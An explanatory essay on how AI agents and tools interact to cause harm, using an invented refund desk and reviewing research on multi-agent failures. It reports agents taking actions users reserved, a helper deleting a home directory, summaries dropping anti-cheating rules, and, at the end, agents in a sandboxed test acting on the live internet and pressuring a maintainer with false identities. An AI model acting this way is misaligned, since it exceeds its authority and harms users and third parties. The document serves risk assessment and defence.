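# Emergent risk from component interaction in adaptive systems and how to assess it

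## What interaction risk is and what an assessment must answer

Interaction risk is the chance that a system's components will cause harm through their effects on one another, in ways that assessing each component alone would miss. Engineers have long studied it in chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear power stations. It also arises in software built around AI models, where organisations connect several models to tools, databases and staff, and some of these parts learn from use. An assessor has to find the harmful combinations, judge how likely and how severe the harm is, and notice when changes in the system have made the findings outdated.

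### An invented example: the refund desk

A fictional online shop has a refund desk made up of six components; all figures here are invented. A planning agent decides what to pay (an agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools as well as producing text). A cheaper reading agent summarises each claim for it. A shared memory stores past decisions for the planning agent to look up. A payment tool sends the money. A person reads the customer's full letter before approving any payment above £500. A weekly retraining process updates the planning agent on the claims the desk approved. The desk decides 2,000 claims in a ten-hour day, or one every 18 seconds. The average claim is £120, so the daily total is £240,000.

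Suppose a customer bought three chairs at £450 each. All three arrived scratched. The courier has already replaced two of them, and the customer says so in the letter. The reading agent fills in the form its designers gave it, which has fields for item, fault and price but none for replacements. The planning agent follows the shop's rule of refunding each faulty item separately and orders three payments of £450. Each is below £500, so the payment tool sends it without human approval. The shop therefore pays £1,350 when it owed only £450. The memory then stores the case as a precedent, and at the end of the week the retraining process uses it as an example of a claim handled well.

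Every component worked as designed, and nobody attacked the desk. The form suits the ordinary claim, in which the shop has not yet replaced anything. Refunding item by item is a reasonable rule. The £500 limit would have caught a single payment of £1,350, because the person would have read the letter. An engineer could repair the desk by changing the form, the rule or the limit, which suggests that none of the three is solely at fault.

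### The terms an assessor needs

A component is any part that acts on others: a model, an agent, a tool, a data store, a person or an organisational process. Including people is standard practice. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide for security engineers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists humans, processes and procedures among the elements of a system, alongside hardware and software. An interaction is any way in which one component changes what another does or the information it receives. The planning agent acted on the person by splitting the refund, so the person never learned that there was anything to approve.

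A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness that an assessor can locate in a particular component. For example, a payment tool might accept orders from any computer on the network. A safeguard is a protective measure, such as the £500 limit. Security frameworks call safeguards "controls", but engineers also use "control" to mean steering a process.

The terms "loss" and "hazard" come from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as deaths, lost money, a damaged reputation or leaked private data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, which engineers can control, unlike the wind or the location of the nearest city. At the refund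 desk, the hazard is that payments go out on an order without anyone having compared their total with what the shop owes. This costs the shop £900 if the courier has replaced two chairs, and nothing if the courier has replaced nothing.

Writers on the subject call such outcomes emergent. A property is emergent when the whole has it and no part does, and the word implies no mystery. SEBoK's *Emergence*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, gives a vehicle's centre of gravity and top speed as simple cases, since both follow from the parts and how they fit together. Safety is a harder case. Leveson (2004) points out in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* that an engineer can measure a valve's reliability by itself, but that calling the valve "safe" is meaningless without describing the plant around it. Similarly, once the planning agent had split the refund for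 the chairs, the total paid on the order was a property of the whole desk, and no component held it. NIST announced its revised guidance as treating security as an emergent property too, and worded the guidance's definition of security to match the prevailing definition of safety.

### Three ways the desk changes

The refund desk is an adaptive system because its behaviour changes with use. Weekly retraining changes the planning agent's model. Memory changes what the model reads without changing the model, so a bad precedent can affect the very next claim. People and outside systems also adapt. Customers learn which wording gets a quick refund, and an approver who has seen months of sound recommendations may start to skim the letters. An assessor who reassesses the desk only when the version number changes will catch the retraining but miss the other changes.

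These changes may follow a direction that an analyst could in principle predict. Leveson, drawing on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, describes people and organisations as searching for cheaper and faster ways to work, which tends to wear down precautions. Software that learns makes assessment harder. Traditional hazard analysis worked well on systems whose behaviour was mostly fixed and whose accidents began with broken parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that AI systems may violate many of those conditions.

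### Risk as three questions

What should the assessor hand over at the end? The most useful answer is still that of Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each row of the answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set:

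R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence", and the refund desk shows why. If the desk wrongly pays twenty average claims every day, the shop loses £2,400 a day. If it wrongly pays every claim on one day in a hundred, the shop loses £240,000 on that day, which also averages £2,400 a day. The formula gives the same result for both, but a shop can budget for the steady loss and might not survive the sudden one. They preferred to keep the triplets and plot them as a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level.

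Risk in this sense also depends on what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox and would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in. The approver at the refund desk is in a similar position, because the payments that went wrong are among those the approver never sees.

The definition has an obvious weak point, since the list of possible scenarios is endless and any analysis stops somewhere. Critics had already raised this objection against a large American study of reactor safety. Kaplan and Garrick replied that every alternative course of action has the same gap, so the gap alone cannot decide between them. They then proposed adding a row, scenario N + 1, for everything that nobody has thought of. The analyst must give that row a probability and can estimate it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability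 in the light of evidence. There is always some evidence, namely that nothing in the row has happened yet.

This is better than saying nothing about unlisted scenarios, but it helps least where a system keeps changing. If unlisted scenarios occur at a steady average rate λ, the chance of seeing none during a time T is e^(−λT). At a rate of one a year, the chance of ten years without one is below 0.01%. The chance of a week without one is about 98%, so such a week is almost no evidence that the rate is lower. No version of the refund desk has a record longer than a week, and experience with earlier versions counts only to the extent that they resemble the present one. Bayes' theorem also gives only a frequency for the extra row, so the analyst must still guess how much damage an unimagined scenario would do. Interaction scenarios are especially likely to end up in that row when analysts build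 their lists one component at a time.

An assessment of the desk must therefore give the scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences, an allowance for scenarios not yet identified, and a statement of how long the answer holds. It can't settle by itself whether the risk is acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick thought no risk could be judged acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for its accompanying benefits, and only if no other option brings the same benefits with less risk. So the shop has to compare the current desk with alternatives, such as a slower desk that checks order totals.

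### Why nobody can check every combination

Six components form 57 combinations of two or more: 15 pairs, 20 groups of three, 15 of four, 6 of five and 1 of all six. For *n* components the number is 2ⁿ − n − 1, so ten components give 1,013 combinations and twenty give over a million.

Checking each of the 57 combinations once is not enough, because what a combination does depends on the condition of its members. If each component had just three conditions worth telling apart (for the person, perhaps, fresh, hurried and absent), the 57 combinations would become 4,077 cases, before anyone varied the order or timing of events. At ten minutes a case, an assessor would need about 680 hours, but the desk retrains after a week, which is only 168 hours.

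Checking only pairs of components would not be enough. According to Leveson and Thomas, studying parts separately and adding up the results is sound only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, form no feedback loops, and interact only in ways that an analyst can examine two at a time. These conditions hold for the weight of a machine but not for the refund desk, because retraining on its own approvals is a feedback loop and the loss on the chairs needed more than two components. If the reading agent had left out the replacements but the planning agent had ordered one payment of £1,350, the person would have read the letter. If the planning agent had split the refund but had all the facts, it would have paid for one chair. The assessor therefore needs a principled way to choose which combinations to examine. One such way is System-Theoretic Process Analysis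 (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, which works backwards from the losses.

### From normal accidents to STAMP

STPA grew out of an argument about whether such accidents are avoidable at all. That argument goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow and the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures there, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled each one separately, but together the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

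Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps cannot wait, their order is fixed and substitutes are few, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can cover for an absent teacher. Perrow held that when a system has both properties, some accidents are "normal", meaning that they are built into the system, however rare they may be, and that trying harder will not remove them. He argued that society should abandon the most dangerous of these systems, shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

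Like Perrow, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focused on interactions, but she drew a more hopeful conclusion. In her model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an accident is a failure to keep a system within safe limits. Safety depends on constraints, such as "the shop never pays more on an order than it owes", and on someone or something that enforces each constraint by acting on the system and watching the result. Broken parts are one of several ways enforcement can fail.

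One of Leveson's cases is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged. A signal of low oil in a gearbox arrived just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer followed its programming and kept the water flow low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The low oil could be counted as a failure, but the loss of the Mars Polar Lander is harder to attribute to one. Its landing legs produced spurious but expected sensor signals as they unfolded. The software interpreted these signals as touchdown, as its specification implied it should, and shut off the engines about 40 metres up.

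In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree with Perrow that complexity and coupling raise risk, and that backup parts can add complexity. They deny that this makes accidents inevitable in whole industries, because engineers largely choose how complex and how tightly coupled a design will be. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a controller's mistake. Backups are also among the weaker protections, and removing the hazard or separating the parts often works better and costs less.

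Leveson and colleagues' appeal to the accident record is less convincing. They note that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, although Perrow's theory places these weapons among the most accident-prone systems. But Perrow expects such accidents to be rare, because many conditions must coincide. He cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as disastrous as the one at Bhopal, India, in 1984, but none met the other conditions for a catastrophe. A clean record over several decades is therefore compatible with either view. Since Perrow also recommends redesign, the remaining dispute is whether designers can learn enough, in time, about the interactions in systems that must stay complex to be worth running. Leveson and colleagues concede that simple, loosely coupled designs are often too inefficient to do the job.

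AI makes that question harder, and there is little evidence so far. Barrett and colleagues, who apply STAMP to AI, agree that harm can arise when every component behaves as intended, but they worked through only a simple arrangement and left systems of several agents for later. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book and written by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that a capable AI system can influence the people and institutions meant to constrain it. The refund desk has a mild version of this problem, because how the planning agent divides payments determines what its human supervisor sees.

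The two traditions lead to different first steps for the shop. Perrow's would be to loosen the coupling, for instance by holding all payments until the evening so that someone has time to notice three refunds on one order. Leveson's would be to make some component responsible for the order total and give it the information it needs to check that total. The evening hold makes every customer wait. The check on totals is quicker, but someone has to keep it working each time the desk retrains.

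## How parts that work can make a system that fails

The refund for the scratched chairs went wrong because the form left out a fact and the planning agent then split a payment, which took the decision away from the person who should have made it. Researchers have begun to measure failures like this in teams of AI agents, where they can compare results on the same task with and without the team. Five mechanisms recur in their work. Teams lose constraints when they divide a task, and summaries leave out evidence. Components gain authority they should not have. Components agree because they share a model or a source. Sometimes one component raises a concern and the others carry on anyway.

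### Dividing a task can drop a constraint

A request usually combines a goal with conditions, such as "refund the customer, but never more than we owe". A coordinating component splits the request into smaller jobs and writes an instruction for each. These instructions convey the goal, because each worker needs to know what to produce. But a condition on the total doesn't apply to any single job, so the coordinator can omit it from every instruction without making any of them look incomplete. The workers then do their jobs correctly, and no component checks the combined result against the condition.

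The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared a single agent with an "AI organisation", a team of agents built on the same model, each with a role and able to message others. All 12 tasks set profit against ethics. Ten were requests to a consultancy for a business proposal and drew on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies, for example over discriminatory lending. The other two were requests to a software team for a program. One program had to pick news articles that would attract many views, from a collection in which false stories attracted more. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

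AI graders gave each proposal a business score and an ethics score. They based the ethics score on the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the programs and counted either views and false articles or costs and missed cases, depending on the task. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, with 15 runs of each consultancy task and 50 of each software task. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single consultancy agent a list of the team's roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion before writing its proposal.

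On average, the organisations did better than single agents at business and worse at ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agent an average of 0.72 for ethics and the organisations 0.38. The AI grader's averages were further apart, at 0.85 and 0.42. The human raters were crowdworkers, so their scores reflect lay opinion, not expert judgement.

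For example, a bank wanted 25% more profit from consumer loans and noted in its request that poorer households and some minority communities brought in the most revenue through late fees and repeated refinancing. In one run, the single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer products instead, scoring 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. An organisation given the same task proposed seeking customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and sending refinancing offers to borrowers about to pay off their loans. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

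In the transcripts, Shen and colleagues found that agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering ethics. The software showed a similar pattern. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a model's predictions with fixed rules against dubious articles, while 37 of the 50 organisations relied on the model's predictions, almost always without explicit safeguards.

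This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it rests on reading transcripts. The researchers also sampled 90 consultancies, and the gap did not depend strongly on their size, hierarchy or degree of specialisation. This is a little surprising if narrow roles are the main cause.

The size of the gap depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because the newer model made single agents and organisations more careful by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap. The two GPT models showed no comparable general gap, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly, so their organisations worked badly. All five are older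 models. The study establishes that a team can behave worse than one of its members would alone, but a company would have to measure the size of the effect for its own model and task.

*When to Use Subagents (2026)* reports that dividing a task among helper agents tends to help when few of its pieces depend on each other, and that a single agent often does better when many do. The refund for the chairs was the second kind of task, because the right payment for each chair depended on what the courier had done about the other two.

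### A summary can lose the evidence

In many systems, one component reads the source and another makes the decision. The first must select what to pass on before anyone knows which detail the decision will depend on. At the refund desk, the designers made that selection when they drew up the form. The form had no field for replacements, so it looked the same whether the courier had replaced two chairs or none, and the planning agent had no way to detect the omission.

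Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured what happens when the less capable component does the reading. They tested Claude Code and Codex, coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI in which a main agent can hand work to helpers, and a small test system of their own. The agents had to answer 180 questions about fictional events from a store of files, to which the researchers added forged records alongside the genuine one. They counted an error when an agent that had answered correctly from the clean files gave the forger's answer after the forgery was added. A strong main agent either read the files itself or relied on a report from a helper that was weaker or equally strong.

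The table gives the share of wrong answers for four types of forgery, labelled A to D. A dash marks a condition the researchers did not run.

| System and forgery | Strong agent alone | Weaker agent alone | Strong agent with weaker reader | Strong agent with equal reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, A | 0.6% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Claude Code, B | 0.6% | 75.6% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Codex, A | 0% | 32.2% | 24.4% | 0.6% |
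| Test system, C | 0% | – | 61.4% | 2.0% |
| Codex, C | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Claude Code, D | 97.2% | – | 96.1% | – |
| Codex, D | 100% | – | 100% | – |

In the first four rows, the strong agents made two errors in 1,080 attempts when they read the files themselves, and far more when a weaker agent read for them. The error rate barely changed when an equally strong agent read for them, so the handover alone does not explain the errors. Handing over the work also caused no errors when the files contained no forgery.

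Delegation made no difference in the last three rows of the table. Forgery D carried no signs of being false, so the strong agents accepted it almost every time with or without a helper. Codex resisted forgery C in both arrangements. A weaker reader adds risk only when it misses something that the stronger agent would have caught. In other conditions, not shown in the table, the strong agent already made a fair number of errors alone, and delegation raised the error rate from 17% to 71% in one case and from 55% to 68% in another.

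The paper's title overstates its results. With forgery B, the pair made far fewer errors than the weaker agent did alone, so the strong agent must have corrected some of the weaker agent's errors. With forgery A in Claude Code, 15 of the pair's 20 errors were on questions that the weaker agent had answered correctly alone. Some of this mismatch is noise, since two measurements of the same question disagreed 13% of the time. But an assessor could not have used the weaker agent's error rate to predict which questions the pair would get wrong.

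In Claude Code, the researchers could read the helpers' reports. With forgery B, the strong agent noticed the signs of forgery in all 180 cases when it opened the file itself, but the weaker agent's report mentioned them in only 96. The strong agent gave the wrong answer after 64% of the reports that omitted the signs and 22% of those that included them. Lost evidence therefore explains some of the errors, but the strong agent also used the evidence less well when it came from a report. When it delegated, it took about half as many steps before answering, which may mean that it checked less. Wang and Mannby present this as a hypothesis. With forgery A, the missing signs did not predict errors.

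A single agent can lose information in the same way over time. An agent that works for hours produces more text than its model can process at once, so the software has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, although the software explicitly prompted for any constraints that should persist.

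The summaries were most likely to drop prohibitions. In 44 real coding sessions, they omitted 37% of the users' statements about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of their statements about what to build. An agent that forgets what it is building can look at the files it has already written, but those files don't record what it was told not to do. For the two models that could take in the most text, earlier and more frequent summaries had little effect on task scores, so an assessor who looked only at performance would miss this loss. Salle and colleagues did not show that the loss led to cheating, which began before the first summary in their runs. *Lost in Context Compaction (2026)* warns that an agent may skip a check the user required or take an action the user forbade.

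### Authority can reach the wrong component

People often ask an assistant to prepare something but keep the final step for themselves. A manager might say, "Check these supplier payments and draft the batch, but pay nothing until I approve." A coordinating agent then tells a worker agent to process the supplier payments, without mentioning the approval. The worker has access to the payment tool and no reason to think it should wait, so it pays. It followed its instructions, and no attacker was involved.

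Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the 600 office tasks in *MasDrift* on this pattern. Each task included work to complete and actions that the user had reserved, and the agents had the tools for both. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, networks of equal agents in 0.7%, and hierarchies in which supervisors passed work down to other agents in 11.7%. The hierarchies also completed 97% of tasks, against about 86% for the other arrangements, so a company that measured only completion would choose the arrangement that most often exceeded its authority.

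Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to supervisors restating the user's request. An agent that receives the request directly sees the limits on it, while a worker in a hierarchy sees only what a supervisor wrote. When the user's constraint was lost, it was lost at the first handover more than 70% of the time. The number of agents alone did not cause the problem, since the rate of reserved actions stayed below 1% in networks of eight equal agents. Going from one level of supervisors to three raised the rate in hierarchies from 2.7% to 19.8%. But deeper hierarchies also involve more handovers and more tool use, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

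A team that mixed two models was less safe than a team made up of either one. When a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, filled every position in a hierarchy, the team took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks. The rate averaged 9.4% when a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Nano, filled every position, and it was 24.9% with Sol as the leader and Nano as the workers. Sol often dropped the user's constraint when it passed on a task, but as a worker it rarely acted on the omission. Nano seldom dropped the constraint as a leader, but as a worker it was readier to act when the constraint was missing. The mixed team therefore paired the leader that was more likely to drop the constraint with the workers that were more likely to act without it.

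Xu and colleagues also describe a real case from July 2026. A user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder, and a helper agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the incident to an agent that had full access to the file system, although the user's request had not authorised that access.

At the refund desk, splitting the payment in effect gave the planning agent the approver's authority, and the payment tool accepted the agent's orders as sufficient permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)*, a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, warns against treating an earlier agent's output as proof of authorisation and recommends checking authority at every privileged action. Xu and colleagues tested two such checks. Comparing each action with the user's original request reduced reserved actions in every team and lowered completion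 by 1.6 percentage points. Passing a list of permissions from agent to agent eliminated reserved actions but blocked so much legitimate work that completion fell by up to 36.3 points. For the chairs, the check would have to cover the order total as well as each payment.

### Agreement may be one opinion repeated

Organisations often add a second component to check the first. The check is most useful if the two make different mistakes. If they make the same ones, their agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct, and people may trust it more than they should.

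Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on its size *k* and on the average correlation φ between its members' errors:

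n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0) and as one vote if they always fail together (φ = 1). Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, but it would have been right almost 100% of the time if their errors had been independent. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. The exact figures may not carry over to other work, because people themselves disagree on many of the items and the models are no longer new. But the panel was also equivalent to between two and two and a half independent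 votes on two other sets of language questions, and to exactly two on a task of choosing the better of two answers.

Supervision by AI has the same weakness. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a supervising model built in the same way as the agents it monitors can share their biases, and that several supervisors may then fail together. The paper is conceptual and does not test this claim, although Kohli's results make it credible.

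Components can also share a source of information. Suppose the shop bought a second planning agent from a different developer and paid a refund only when both agreed. If both read the same form, neither would learn about the replaced chairs, and both would approve the payments despite using different models. A checker that read the customer's letter or the courier's records might catch the mistake, even if it used the same model as the planning agent.

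### A concern may change nothing

In some failures, one component detects the problem. Shen and colleagues saw consultancy agents object to unethical proposals by email. Other agents that were busy with their own tasks ignored these emails and left the objectors out of later ones. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mainly from agents that had gone along with the plan. Other teams acknowledged the objection without changing the plan. For example, the organisation advising the bank still planned to target poorer districts, and added a section on documents that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

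The software teams had formal reviewers, but they helped little. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that would maximise false stories and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method, yet approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. An assessor who sees a review step on a diagram therefore still has to find out what the reviewer compares and what happens after a rejection.

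Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a simple mathematical account of when a correct minority can win. They consider a group of models choosing between a right and a wrong answer over several rounds of discussion. A model that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability *c*. If it hides its view, it also comes to adopt the majority's answer with probability *a*. If it speaks up, the visible disagreement prompts models to reconsider, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly this moves them towards the right answer on balance. When almost everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the small group that is right by

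1 + (1 − c)γ − ca

The second term is the gain from open disagreement, and the third is the loss from models that hide their view and then change it. The group grows only if the gain is larger, which means that *c* must be below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

When γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55. If dissenters hide their view 30% of the time, the correct group grows by 27% a round at first. If they hide it 80% of the time, the group shrinks by 28% a round and the wrong answer prevails.

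The formula separates two faults: dissenters may stay silent, or they may speak without the rest reconsidering. Making it easier to speak helps with the first but does little for the second. Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates for nine models by comparing what each said in discussion with what it answered when asked privately. As the formula predicts, discussion helped less as *c* rose further above its critical value. But when the researchers stopped four of the models from hiding their views, only one gained much from discussion. The other three had already been saying in public what they answered in private. The mathematical model leaves out a lot, including how good an argument is, and the evidence for it comes from structured exchanges with a known right answer.

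According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back (2026)*, teams of language models performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member could have, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more.

### Interaction can also lower risk

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* also reports that the tendency to compromise made teams more robust to a member trying to mislead them. Discussion can correct a group that starts out wrong, if dissenters speak and others listen. In Wang and Mannby's experiment with forgery B, adding a strong agent to a weak one cut the error rate from 76% to 42%. Whether that pairing is a risk or a safeguard depends on which agent would otherwise have worked alone.

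The clearest example comes from a simulation in the same paper. An attacker misled a worker agent, which reported its conclusion to a second agent that had never seen the source. Five models served as the second agent, and they repeated the error in 95% to 98% of cases. The researchers then added a verifier that gave the second agent the original record. The workers were as misled as before, but the second agents made no errors in 780 attempts.

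For the refund desk, the equivalent would be a component that retrieves the customer's letter whenever several payments go out on one order. This would restore the fact that the form removes, but it would also add a connection, and so more combinations to examine. An assessor who only counted connections would score the change as an increase in risk.

### Beyond small teams

These experiments involve small teams working on one task at a time. Larger and longer-lived systems may fail in ways that such tests cannot show. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, collects 17 risks from published research and from its own two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about a welfare system. It sorts the risks into seven groups, paraphrased here.

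| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Communication | Agents exchange too little to do the job; agents react badly when others change their behaviour; exchanges become chaotic or opaque |
| Start-up | Early decisions, including wrong ones, spread and become fixed |
| Limit (long-run) | Quality falls as agents supply one another's training data; closely linked agents amplify errors; different agents converge on the same harmful behaviour; agents adapt sensibly to a harmful pattern and so reinforce it |
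| Exit | Some agents lose trust in the rest and leave |
| Coalitions | Agents form echo chambers; a small group steers a larger one; agents collude without an explicit agreement |
| Resources | Agents misuse a shared resource; the system allocates resources unfairly |
| Complexity | Unforeseen harmful behaviour develops; safe agents form an unsafe system; several effects combine unpredictably |

A few of these overlap with the mechanisms above, but most concern what happens after many rounds or among agents that serve different owners. In the welfare scenario, government agents single out some applicants for extra checks. The applicants, or agents acting for them, respond by claiming less. The government's agents take the drop in claims as a drop in need, and the budget shrinks. Each party has responded reasonably to what it could see, but people who need help no longer get it. A test of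 one claim or one week would show nothing unusual.

Some entries rest on experiments. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation in which groups of agents had to share a limited resource without exhausting it. The best of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, though those models are now old. Other entries, including much of the welfare scenario, are extrapolations from the record of simpler automated systems. Darius and colleagues say their list is incomplete, give no probabilities, and leave prevention for later work.

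The table is therefore more useful for raising questions than for ranking dangers. At the refund desk, the long-run group points to the weekly retraining on the desk's own approvals.

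## Decide whether a list of assets and safeguards is enough

An ordinary security assessment might catch some of these failures, and most organisations already do one. The assessor lists the organisation's assets, looks for weaknesses in each and assigns safeguards. Auditors are familiar with this kind of framework, and it usually costs less to apply than an analysis of a whole system. Before the shop pays for anything more, it should find out whether such a list would cover the losses it cares about.

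### From a list of assets to a remaining risk

Version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (2024) groups security work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. "Identify" covers the list of assets and the risk assessment. Two other NIST documents add detail. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) explains how to rate each risk, and SP 800-53 lists safeguards such as access limits, audit logs and staff training.

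NIST describes risk as a chain in which a threat source starts an event, the event exploits a vulnerability, and the organisation suffers harm. The source may be an attacker, a careless employee, a failing disk or a flood. The assessor rates how likely the event is to begin and how likely it is to do harm once it has begun, given the safeguards in place. The assessor combines these ratings into an overall likelihood, then combines that with the size of the harm to get the level of risk. The ratings often run from "very low" to "very high". A manager then decides whether to accept the risk that remains after the safeguards, reduce it further, share it with an insurer or partner, or stop the activity.

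The international standard ISO/IEC 27005 takes much the same approach. *Risk Management & Governance* (Burnap, 2021), a chapter of a UK reference work on cyber security, compares the standard's 2018 edition with NIST's guide. The standard lets assessors choose their technique but requires them to specify threats, vulnerabilities and impacts. The 2022 edition also lets them start from events and their consequences instead of from assets.

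Assessors of software weaknesses often start with a score that someone else has worked out. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates one weakness at a time from 0 to 10. An analyst records how an attacker could reach the weakness, how difficult the attack is, what access it needs, and how badly it would affect the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a formula turns these answers into a number. Suppose the refund desk's payment tool accepted orders from any computer on the shop's own network. An attacker there could easily send false orders without a password or anyone's help, but could not read data or stop the service. CVSS version 3.1 gives that weakness a base score of 6.5, or "medium". The base score measures severity and leaves out what the shop stands to lose, so it would be the same whether the tool paid out £5 or £5 million a day.

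### A register with six low ratings

The table below shows what a risk register for the fictional refund desk might look like. The shop rates the impact of an event as low if it costs less than £1,000, moderate up to £50,000, and high above that.

| Component | Weakness | Safeguard | Likelihood | Impact | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | Misreads a claim | Short form with fixed fields; weekly accuracy check | Low | Low | Low |
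| Planning agent | Breaks a refund rule | Tests on the written rules after each retraining | Low | Low | Low |
| Shared memory | An outsider inserts false precedents | Only the desk can add entries | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Payment tool | Accepts orders from other computers | Takes orders only from the planning agent; needs approval above £500 | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Approver | Approves a wrong payment | Reads the customer's full letter | Low | Moderate | Low |
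| Retraining process | Learns from false examples | Uses only claims that the desk approved | Low | Moderate | Low |

An auditor could check every line of the list and find nothing to correct, even on the day the customer wrote about the three scratched chairs. The shop lost £900 although none of the six weaknesses was involved.

One such loss is minor and rates low on the shop's scale. But it can recur on any order for several items, and the register has no row for it. An assessor could add one after hearing about the chairs, but thinking of it beforehand is harder because the assessor looks for what could go wrong with each component separately.

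### A real test in which the sandbox held

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had a related problem in July 2026. It was testing agents on a security challenge, using a simulated network in a sandbox, an environment closed off from its other systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of 122 runs with seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

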